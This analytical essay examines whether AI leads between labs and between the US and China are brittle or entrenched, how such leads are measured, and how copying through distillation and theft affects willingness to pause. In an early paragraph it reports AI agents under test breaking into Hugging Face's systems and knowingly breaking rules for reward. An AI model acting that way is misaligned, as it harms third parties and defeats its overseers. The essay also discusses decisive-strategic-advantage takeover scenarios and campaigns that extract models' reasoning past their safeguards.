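# Brittle and entrenched leads in AI: how the durability of an advantage affects willingness to pause

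## What makes an AI lead brittle or entrenched, and why it bears on pausing

An AI lead is the gap between one actor's AI capabilities and another's, usually given as the number of months the follower would need to match what the leader has today. The United States holds a lead over China, and companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold smaller ones over each other. How long a lead would last starts to matter when somebody asks its holder to pause. If a leading laboratory or country's advisers want it to halt work on stronger systems for a year, it needs to know what it would lose in that year and whether it could get it back.

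A leader's willingness to pause depends on the kind of lead it has. Rivals can close a brittle lead quickly through copying, theft, independent discovery or investment. An entrenched lead persists or grows, either because rivals cannot obtain what produces it or because being ahead speeds up further progress. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) says the debate rests mostly on competing intuitions, with no shared way to tell a temporary head start from one that compounds.

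In 2026, AI developers faced real calls to pause. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published investigations in August. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite both investigations as evidence that current systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. By late July, employees of several laboratories had signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which argues that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for a slower pace at the frontier, and OpenAI temporarily halted some of its training. Donald Trump's position was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall et al., 2026).

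### What stopping can mean

People use "pause" for several different things, and these use up a lead at different rates.

A pause is a temporary halt to developing more capable AI systems. If the rival continues at its old speed, the leader loses about a month of its lead for each month it pauses. Pacing is a milder measure in which the leader deliberately runs frontier research below its maximum speed while existing systems stay in use. A laboratory that works at two-thirds speed for a year loses roughly four months of its lead.

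A laboratory that delays a release finishes a model but keeps it off the market, which can look the same as a pause to outsiders. The laboratory loses revenue but little of its capability lead, because it continues its research internally and rivals cannot study an unreleased model.

A moratorium is a halt that a rule or agreement imposes on many actors, so no participant can lift it alone. The pause Anthropic proposed in 2026 is close to a moratorium. According to a commentary from Fudan University, frontier laboratories in several countries would stop together, subject to effective verification, and both the United States and China would have to take part. "AI 2040", a roadmap by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and many co-authors, also aims at a joint delay. As Lawfare describes it, the two countries would be extremely open with each other about their AI research to prevent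 racing.

A working moratorium freezes the lead, so the lead's durability matters less, except if some parties cheat or when the halt ends. But campaigners may not get a working moratorium. *We're not ready*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that calls for a pause might produce a "partial pause", in which regulation binds some countries but not others. The countries it binds would in effect be pausing unilaterally, so the durability of their lead would matter a great deal.

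### Two tests of a lead

The durability of a lead depends first on whether the leader can keep others from using whatever put it ahead, a property economists call excludability. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) distinguishes this from rivalry. A good is rival if one person's use of it precludes another's. An engineer's skill is rival, since the engineer can only be in one place and training a second engineer costs as much as training the first. A design is nonrival because any number of firms can use it at once, and copying it costs next to nothing compared with creating it. Whether the design is excludable depends on both technology and law. Romer's example is program code, which an owner can protect with encryption or a legal ban on copying. He concludes that technology is nonrival and only partially excludable, so inventors capture enough of the benefit to make research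 worth paying for, and the rest spills over to others.

He gives the example of a disk drive maker. If the firm doubles its factories and workers, it doubles its output without redesigning the drive. If it also doubles its engineering hours and designs a drive that holds 50% more, output triples. A rival who obtains the design still needs a factory but can skip the engineering hours, which makes copying very attractive.

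An AI laboratory's lead consists of several such goods. The weights of a trained model (the file of numbers that makes it work) are like Romer's design, in that a thief can copy the file while the owner still has it. Research methods are also nonrival, and departing staff take them along. Chips are rival, which makes them much easier to withhold. Anthropic bases its argument on this in a May 2026 essay on the United States and China. It calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models, says democracies hold a substantial lead in it, and sees the present task as largely one of not squandering that lead. But withholding these goods does not stop a competitor from having the same ideas independently or learning to make chips.

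The other test is whether a lead is self-reinforcing, meaning that its size raises the rate at which it grows. The mechanism most people have in mind is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. More ordinary loops exist as well, through customers, data and money. A lead can pass either test without passing the other:

| | Does not feed on itself | Feeds on itself |
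|---|---|---|
| **Rivals can obtain what produces it** | A training method that rivals can work out soon after the product appears | Models that rivals copy, while wide use brings the leader data and revenue |
| **Rivals cannot obtain it** | A larger stock of advanced chips, behind export controls | AI researchers that a laboratory runs only in-house and that improve their own successors |

A lead in training methods is clearly brittle. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz gives the example of r1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It was almost as good as OpenAI's o1 and came out, by his count, only a few weeks later. A lead in chips is more durable, but it lasts only as long as the restrictions that protect it, and Mateusz doubts that China will depend on foreign chips in the long run.

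A lead that grows even as knowledge leaks to the follower is the least intuitive of the four. In Sytsma's economic model, a gap can widen "even when knowledge diffuses", because the leader learns from deploying its systems and spends the proceeds on more hardware. The follower copies last year's model but still falls further behind, and past a certain point, which Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage, it can no longer restore the balance. The result comes from a simulation in which AI substitutes perfectly for human labour, so it shows that such a lead is possible but gives little evidence about whether anyone has one.

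### Decisive strategic advantage, and the case that technology spreads

The most extreme claims about entrenchment depend on the in-house AI researchers in the last cell. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages large enough for their holder to achieve "complete world domination". Katja Grace (2014) explains what would produce one in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter. Leading projects in past technologies were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If AI capabilities rise fast enough, a project that close behind could still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. The gap would be wider if ideas spread slowly, or if AI systems kept secrets better than employees do because they had no divided loyalties.

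Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a decisive advantage does not require a sudden jump. He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have had the equivalent of at least a 400-point chess rating advantage over the whole world of thirty years earlier, a gap at which the stronger player wins about 90 percent of the time. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860, once iron-hulled steamships arrived. He inferred that if a thirty-year lead was enough then, a lead of four months to three years should be enough at the speed he assumed for AI.

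Kokotajlo thought one project could stay that far ahead if it hoarded its own discoveries while using everyone else's public ones. He argued that leaks and spying would not speed up a hundredfold along with the research, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its bomb four years after the United States. Britain, by contrast, failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled blueprints past customs officers, but Kokotajlo replied that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more.

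Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had already made the opposing case in a guest contribution to Grace's post. New technologies usually spread. A small group with an advantage still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world put together, and it normally earns more by selling its technology than by sitting on it. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable and unlikely. (A team that commands a larger share of the world's resources would need a smaller jump, so the figure should not be carried over to a superpower.)

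In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo admits that his argument had a serious flaw because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that the follower lacks. If the follower finds 30 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If everyone's research speeds up tenfold, the follower needs less than four months to find the same 90 ideas.

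His model generalizes the point. Each project progresses in proportion to the ideas it can use and shares none of its own. If the leader has A(t) ideas at time t, the follower has A(t − τ), where τ is the original delay. The gap in ideas keeps growing, while τ never changes. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp three seconds apart, where the distance between them grows but the delay stays at three seconds. If only a tenth of the leader's new ideas are private and the rest are public, its lead in ideas still grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks sharply.

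This correction probably matters more than the original argument to someone considering a pause. A leader three months ahead can pause for about three months, however many discoveries separate it from the follower. Its power to dominate a rival seems to depend more on how many discoveries ahead it is, and Kokotajlo leaned towards this view when a commenter raised it. As research accelerates, a lead of the same length can therefore become more threatening to the follower without giving the leader more time to pause.

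Christiano and Kokotajlo ended up closer to agreement than they began. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but he still doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could still do it, though nobody has tested either view.

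How durable a lead is also depends on what the leader could do with it. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed in all three, and that in the 1950s it did not strike Moscow to stop the Soviet Union from catching up. He thinks a large but not decisive lead would leave only a short window to make it permanent, and no obvious way to do so. These cases are decent evidence about how governments behave, but weaker evidence about a technological gap as large as the one Bostrom had in mind.

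### Why durability has no single effect on willingness to pause

It is only partly true that a durable lead makes its holder willing to pause and a fragile one makes it unwilling.

If a laboratory with a brittle three-month lead stops for a year and its rivals don't, it finishes about nine months behind. But it was going to lose that lead soon anyway, and it can catch up the way its rivals did, by copying, hiring and spending. A state might tolerate the setback, but a company might not survive it if customers and investors leave in the meantime. The gain in safety is also small, because rivals so close behind will build the dangerous systems nearly on schedule. According to the Fudan commentary, Anthropic also reasoned that a laboratory that halts alone falls behind technically and commercially without getting the safety it wanted.

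The holder of an entrenched lead can slow down by months to take more care and still be ahead. Amodei made a similar argument in an interview with ChinaTalk. He called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, and he wanted the United States to lead partly because a racing dynamic sets in when it doesn't.

This reserve may be smaller than it looks when the lead is self-reinforcing, since a pause stops the research that was making the lead grow while the follower's own feedback loop continues. Rendall and colleagues point out that states which feared a rival's decisive advantage have historically resorted to preventive war. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war rather than accept the other's decisive advantage,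 especially if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves. Short of war, a follower has little reason to sign a moratorium that would keep it permanently in second place.

Both sides have the most reason to race when the lead is brittle now but they expect it to become entrenched at some future threshold, such as when AI systems take over AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, describes this combination in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that China is still in the race. If he is right, being four months behind matters little in most years but could be decisive in the year of the threshold. Nobody knows which year that is, so the leader cannot safely choose a time to stop, and the follower has to catch up before the lead becomes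 entrenched.

The expectation alone is enough to produce this behaviour. Mateusz mainly worries that the threshold may be out of practical reach, and that the two countries would then run all the risks of a race and end in something like a nuclear stand-off. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who go further and argue that espionage could make any AI advantage short-lived. If that is true, a lead stays brittle even past the threshold, and a leader that pauses for a year has much less to fear from finishing second.

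## Measuring how far ahead the leader is

To express a lead in months, an analyst picks a score on a test and counts the months between the leader's first model to reach it and the follower's first model to match it. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024, which put China 14 months behind.

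Epoch repeats this calculation for every day since 2023 on its own scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one number. GPT-5 scores 150 on this index. Epoch takes that day's best Chinese score and works out how much earlier the best American model last scored at that level or below, treating scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

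This gap is backward-looking, because it is the age of the American performance that China has just matched. A leader considering a pause needs to know the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current performance. The blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated both in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 in July. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 scored about as well as American models had five months earlier. But Anthropic had released a much stronger model, Mythos Preview, in April. If Chinese models stayed on trend, they would match it in March 2027, 11 months after its release, with a range of about 9 to 14 months.

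Neither figure is exactly how long the leader could pause. If American laboratories had stopped in mid-July, they would have had just under eight months, until March, before Chinese laboratories caught up, because three months of the lead had already passed. The estimate is also rough. Kimi K3's score was preliminary, scaling01 converted Mythos Preview's score from Anthropic's own version of the index, and the trend line assumes that Chinese laboratories would keep their pace even with nobody ahead of them to learn from.

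Measuring a lead in points can give a different result from measuring it in time. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight index points. It also reports that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining eight points takes about seven months. Sudden jumps probably explain part of the discrepancy. When a leader releases a much stronger model, the gap in points widens that day, but the gap in months doesn't, because it is counted from the date the leader passed the follower's score.

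The four-month and seven-month figures are related, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. But the difference between them does not show that China is catching up, since the open-weight group also includes American models and the two figures cover different periods.

### What government testers have found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5 (CAISI 2026). CAISI used a method from school testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI chose the abilities and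 difficulties that best fitted all the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a gap of only two months. Both results can be accurate, because V4 Pro is much closer to the frontier on some tests than on others. It scored 97 percent to GPT-5.5's 100 on one mathematics contest, but 44 percent to 78 on PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and keeps private. The private results deserve more weight because a developer can't train for questions it has never seen. CAISI also committed to its list of tests in advance. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* nonetheless suggests that the agency may have a political agenda, and notes that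 CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, looks only at hacking and estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. It also warns that the narrowing gap does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview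 and GPT-5.5 made in April.

UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, the model reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20 cases. The agencies did not estimate the gap in months. A follower can evidently be close on short tasks and still far behind on long, difficult ones.

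By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cited an Epoch estimate of a six-to-seven-month lead and a projection that it could widen to nine months. By contrast, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded to Kimi K3 with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

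### Why the estimates disagree

The size of a measured lead depends heavily on the test. scaling01 put Kimi K3 a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on Epoch's, using the same method for both. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. Many laboratories buy training data for the benchmarks they trail on, as Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains, so a follower tends to close the gap first on widely watched tests.

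The method behind an index can also change between measurements. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Opus 5 scored 63. In November, after Artificial Analysis had changed its method, Ahmed reported 65 for the United States and 47 for China. The gap had grown from three points to 18, and nobody can tell from the scores alone how much of that growth was American progress. Ranks are an even worse measure of the gap. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by September because American companies had released newer models.

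A benchmark is saturated when the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so it can no longer distinguish between them. In CAISI's evaluation, for example, GPT-5.5 had no room left to score higher on the mathematics contest. A laboratory could double its lead in mathematics without changing the results of such a test.

Preference rankings also make differences between models look smaller. On the platform Arena, users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Kimi K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), when common estimates still put China six to 12 months behind. If both models answer an everyday question well, the vote depends on style or chance and doesn't reflect the stronger model's ability to handle a week-long research task.

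Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the gap on preference rankings at 2.7 percent. These rankings use ratings like those in chess, which have an arbitrary zero point, so a percentage gap has no fixed meaning. If the top model is rated 1,500, a 2.7 percent gap is about 40 points, and the higher-rated model would win about 56 percent of votes. This doesn't translate into a lead in months, and neither does the "around 3 percent" in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) from China Daily, a state newspaper.

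Even a good index has a wide margin of error. The 90 percent interval around Kimi K3's preliminary score runs from 153.9 to 158.2, which is equivalent to almost four months of frontier progress. Evaluators can also disagree about the size of the gap between two models. CAISI found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, but in Epoch AI's data the two are 6.5 points apart, or more than five months of frontier progress.

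All these estimates date models by their public release, so they miss models that laboratories are using only internally. An analysis in ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models back for months, whereas Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would bring Epoch's average to nine months. This is one person's estimate, but it is plausible, since Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its release. The estimates also leave out models that are never released, and OpenAI cancelled a planned release in September.

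The correction also depends on company policy. If American laboratories start testing models for longer before release, the gap between publicly released models will shrink, and an observer could mistake their caution for Chinese progress.

### Comparing compute

Capability scores measure what each side has built so far. Compute, the processing power of a side's AI chips, is a better guide to what it can build next and how fast it could catch up after falling behind. People cite three different compute ratios, which appear to contradict each other.

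In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the ratio between the top American laboratories and the Chinese ones at about 16 to 1.

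| Ratio | American side | Chinese side | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | The whole country | The whole country | How much AI each country could run, or give to a national project |
| 3.5 to 1 | One leading laboratory | One counterpart | How fast two individual laboratories can do research |
| 16 to 1 | The top laboratories | The Chinese laboratories, including compute they rent abroad | How fast each side's frontier should advance |

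The ratios of 9 and 16 are compatible if American laboratories hold a larger share of their country's compute than Chinese laboratories do of theirs. If American laboratories had half of America's compute, Chinese laboratories would need a little over a quarter of China's. The ratios of 16 and 3.5 are harder to reconcile. The Chinese counterpart in Parrack's comparison may be among the best-supplied Chinese companies. Four or five American laboratories, each with 3.5 times its compute, would together have about 16 times as much, and the smaller Chinese laboratories would add little to China's side. Alternatively, the two estimates may conflict.

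Parrack's analysis also gives a ratio of 17 to 1, which is easy to confuse with IFP's figure. It compares the compute the United States and China would have left for running AI systems if China used half of its total for research and the United States matched that amount. With China's total as one unit, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China half a unit. This assumes that American research uses only half a unit in total. If three American laboratories each used that much, the ratio would fall to 15 to 1.

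The right compute ratio for a decision about pausing depends on who would be racing whom. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies stay separate. The relevant ratio would then be between one American laboratory and all of China, and none of the published ratios measures that. If that laboratory held a fifth of American compute, its advantage over China would be less than two to one.

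IFP infers from the 16 to 1 ratio that the American lead should be about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. The measured gap is about half that, and copying may explain much of the difference.

### What the lead is a lead in

Colin Kahl rejects the idea of a single contest in his essay *The Myth of the AI Race*, and RAND analysts have counted five separate races. Frontier capability, deployment, robotics, energy and military use can each have a different leader. In written testimony to a US House committee, Chan put China's best models several months or more behind, but also described national programmes to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery and government. A country with the second-best models could still lead in using AI in its factories.

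In 2025 the security company Recorded Future assessed funding, regulation, talent, diffusion, models and compute separately, and found China behind or not clearly ahead in each. Anthropic, which sells models and campaigns for tighter controls on its Chinese competitors, distinguishes a lead in model intelligence from leads in adoption and global distribution. These leads can change independently. An early CAISI evaluation found DeepSeek's models behind on performance, cost, security and adoption, though their global use was rising fast. By the time of V4 Pro, DeepSeek was still behind on performance but cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

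A pause in developing stronger models puts the frontier lead at risk, but not most other kinds of lead. Parrack argues that even if Chinese models caught up, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China, in the economy or the armed forces. A government that mainly wants wide deployment can therefore accept a longer pause than one that needs the best model. Cyber defence depends more on having the best model. UK AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers get similar capabilities without safeguards.

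### What to record before calling a lead large or small

- The models on each side, their release dates and, where known, when their developers began using them internally.
- Whether the gap looks backward or forward, and if forward, whether the count starts today or at the leader's last release.
- The test and its version, whether developers could have trained for it, and how close the leader is to the maximum score.
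- The gap in points as well as in months, with the margin of error.
- Whether the comparison is between countries, between individual laboratories or between open and closed models.
- The compute on each side, who can pool it, and whether the count includes rented capacity.
- The use in which the lead is supposed to matter.
- Who made the estimate, and what they stand to gain from a large or a small number.

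## Testing whether rivals can copy their way to the frontier

China lags the United States by only about half as much as its shortage of computing power would suggest. If copying explains the difference, the American lead is more brittle than the chip figures imply, but the United States could lengthen it by stopping the copying. ChinaTalk uses "drafting" for all the ways a follower benefits from having someone ahead, as a cyclist does by riding behind another to keep pace with far less effort. These benefits differ in what the follower gets, how soon, and whether anyone can stop it.

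### Publications, staff and open models

Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. A published paper gives followers the method immediately, but they still need chips, data and engineers to use it.

A laboratory can stop publishing, but it can't easily hide that something works. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, the reasoning model it released in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that models improve when they compute for longer before answering. OpenAI could have kept this secret only by not releasing o1. Once competitors knew the goal was achievable, they could redirect their efforts toward it. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1. (Mateusz's count of a few weeks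 presumably starts from the full version of o1, released in December.)

Researchers who change employer take unpublished methods with them. American laboratories can pay people to stay, but China depends less than it used to on recruiting them. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Captain Kyle Dotterrer cites a talent survey in which the share of top AI researchers working at American institutions fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while China's rose from 11 to 28 percent. Nearly all of R1's roughly 200 authors studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had studied nowhere else.

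An open-weight release gives the follower a finished model on the day it appears. When the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, outside developers produced improved variants within weeks. The leading American laboratories can prevent this by keeping their weights private, and they mostly do. But Chinese laboratories also learn from each other's open models. Chan describes a DeepSeek design, adopted by Z.ai and others, that cuts the computing power and memory a model needs. If one Chinese laboratory makes an advance, the others can copy it without access to American models.

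### Distillation

In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) defines distillation as prompting one AI model to generate outputs that can serve as training data for another. A rival that distills a stronger model gets some of its skills, but not its weights or the methods used to build it.

Distillation has become more attractive because American laboratories now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model works towards a goal by trial and error. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, they spend more than half of their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Trial and error is slow and expensive, but a follower can skip much of it by training on another model's finished answers. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small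 model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

Distillation reduces the cost of catching up, but it still requires chips, and a laboratory with very few can't make full use of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that the result depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and partly on how much compute it has for training.

Most of the evidence about the scale of distillation comes from the companies whose models Chinese laboratories are copying. In early 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published reports on campaigns they attributed to Chinese firms. Anthropic's was the most detailed. Toner says it described DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on agentic coding, in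 which a model writes and tests software by itself.

The numbers in Anthropic's September report were much larger. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, and more than 12 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of silently passing some of their customers' requests on to Claude. Two days earlier, the FBI and other US agencies had named six Chinese companies they accused of systematically mining American models since 2024.

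These counts are Anthropic's own and depend on its judgement of who was behind the accounts and why. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains that a single request can look harmless and that the company identifies campaigns by patterns across many accounts. The rise from 16 million to more than 151 million could therefore reflect better detection as well as more copying. China's commerce ministry called the American accusations baseless in fact and law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

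Evidence from outside the American companies confirms that distillation is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, and found that the technique had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. But much of the evidence concerns small, cheap models for tasks in industry, so it reveals little about how much distillation helps the best Chinese laboratories. Distillation is not illegal in itself. Toner describes the campaigns as breaches of the American companies' terms of service. Chinese officials defended the technique as standard when US officials raised it in July, though they said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property.

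The American laboratories now hide their models' full reasoning and screen for attempts to extract it. In October, Anthropic said this had cut the data that distillers harvest by about 90 to 99 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI said its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning had fallen from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Both figures are self-reported. Anthropic's range is also wide, since ten times as much data gets through with a 90 percent cut as with a 99 percent cut.

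ChinaTalk explains why even a 99 percent cut in extracted reasoning may leave a lot to copy. A customer who uses a model to write software has to receive the code, and can run tests to check that it works. A Chinese laboratory can train on that code without seeing the reasoning. This matters because China seems to have copied most in agentic coding, where it is closest to the frontier, and because AI research is mostly software work. A grey market also resells access to Claude in China, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

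To stop distillation completely, a lab would have to restrict access to the model it sells. Even Anthropic's milder measures might cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to the Hindustan Times.

### Theft, and waiting for prices to fall

Theft could eliminate a lead faster than anything else. A rival that steals a model's weights has the leader's current system immediately and only needs chips to run it. A rival that steals research secrets benefits more slowly but may gain something more valuable, the knowledge needed to build the next system. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal most of it overnight. Citing a 2024 RAND report, he says frontier laboratories are not on track to secure themselves against a state and would probably need help.

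It is hard to know how often this has happened. Arbel and Tokson mention at least one known breach in which someone took proprietary data from a major AI company, and warn that others may have gone undetected. The measured gap is slightly reassuring, because Chinese companies that regularly had the latest American weights would probably not be releasing models seven months behind. But a government that stole weights might keep them for its own use, and then the theft would not show up in public benchmarks. Parrack thinks pacing would help by giving laboratories time to improve their security before they build something more valuable.

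Followers can also gain by waiting. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for the newest datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly. Vendors often sell the same material more widely and much more cheaply some months later. ChinaTalk imagines two identical laboratories, one of which waits a few months and pays a tenth of the price. It gets the same training results and can spend the savings elsewhere. Neither hiding a model's reasoning nor improving computer security prevents this. A leader could demand exclusive contracts, but it would presumably have to compensate the vendor for lost sales.

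### How much of the gap copying explains

The 16 to 1 compute ratio from the think tank IFP implies a 13-month lead over China. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI has measured.

IFP calibrated its 6.5-month figure on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1. These are an imperfect guide because DeepSeek was copying its own model with full access to its reasoning, whereas a laboratory copying a rival's model has less access. Recovering part of a score on a mathematics test is also not the same as recovering months of general progress. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates that without distillation, the gap could almost double from the three to six months that researchers estimate.

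The match with Epoch's figure is weaker support than it appears, because the 13 months depend heavily on which compute ratio is used. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so the ratio is best measured in doublings. A ratio of 16 to 1 is four doublings, so 13 months works out to about 3.25 months per doubling. But Parrack's ratio for individual laboratories is only about 3.5 to 1. At 3.25 months per doubling, that implies a lead of just under six months, which is close to the observed gap even without any copying.

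The right ratio depends on how much American laboratories learn from each other. If ideas move freely between them, their combined compute pushes the frontier forward and 16 to 1 is closer, whereas the ratio between individual laboratories is better if each keeps its discoveries to itself. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, in which case distillation would explain a smaller share of the gap than IFP attributes to it.

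The result also depends on the size of the gap. If the gap is nine months, as ChinaTalk estimates, subtracting it from the 13 months that the compute advantage predicts leaves only four to attribute to distillation. ChinaTalk nonetheless suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, since it includes theft, research gossip and cheaper data. Adding that to a nine-month gap would give over 15 months, more than the predicted 13.

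Chinese laboratories might also be closing the gap with better algorithms of their own. Some of their work is clearly original, and Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS judged some of DeepSeek's innovations "genuinely new", according to Fortune (2025). ChinaTalk doubts that this explains much, because laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and should find more improvements, and because Chinese discoveries also reach American laboratories. This argument is reasonable, but it is based on expectations rather than measurements. Distillation seems to be worth some months to China, but it seems unwise to plan a pause around the figure of 6.5 months.

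### The argument that AI leads do not last

Several writers conclude from this leakage that no AI lead is worth giving up safety for. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that extra speed produces a durable lead, that regulation slows innovation, and that being ahead makes a country safer. He disputes the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. "When advantages evaporate in months", he writes, it makes no sense to trade permanent safety for temporary speed.

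Arbel and Tokson argue that racing ahead can speed up a competitor, and they think o1 did this. In their view, much of the American lead before o1 rested on compute, data and capital. They argue that once OpenAI had shown that a new algorithmic approach worked, competition shifted to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could both follow and innovate.

Dotterrer reaches a similar conclusion from military history. The physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for decades, but only nine countries have ever built a nuclear weapon, because enriched uranium is hard to make and can be kept from others. But the materials for AI are on sale around the world, so he expects ideas to spread within months or even weeks and the advantage to go to whoever puts them to use fastest.

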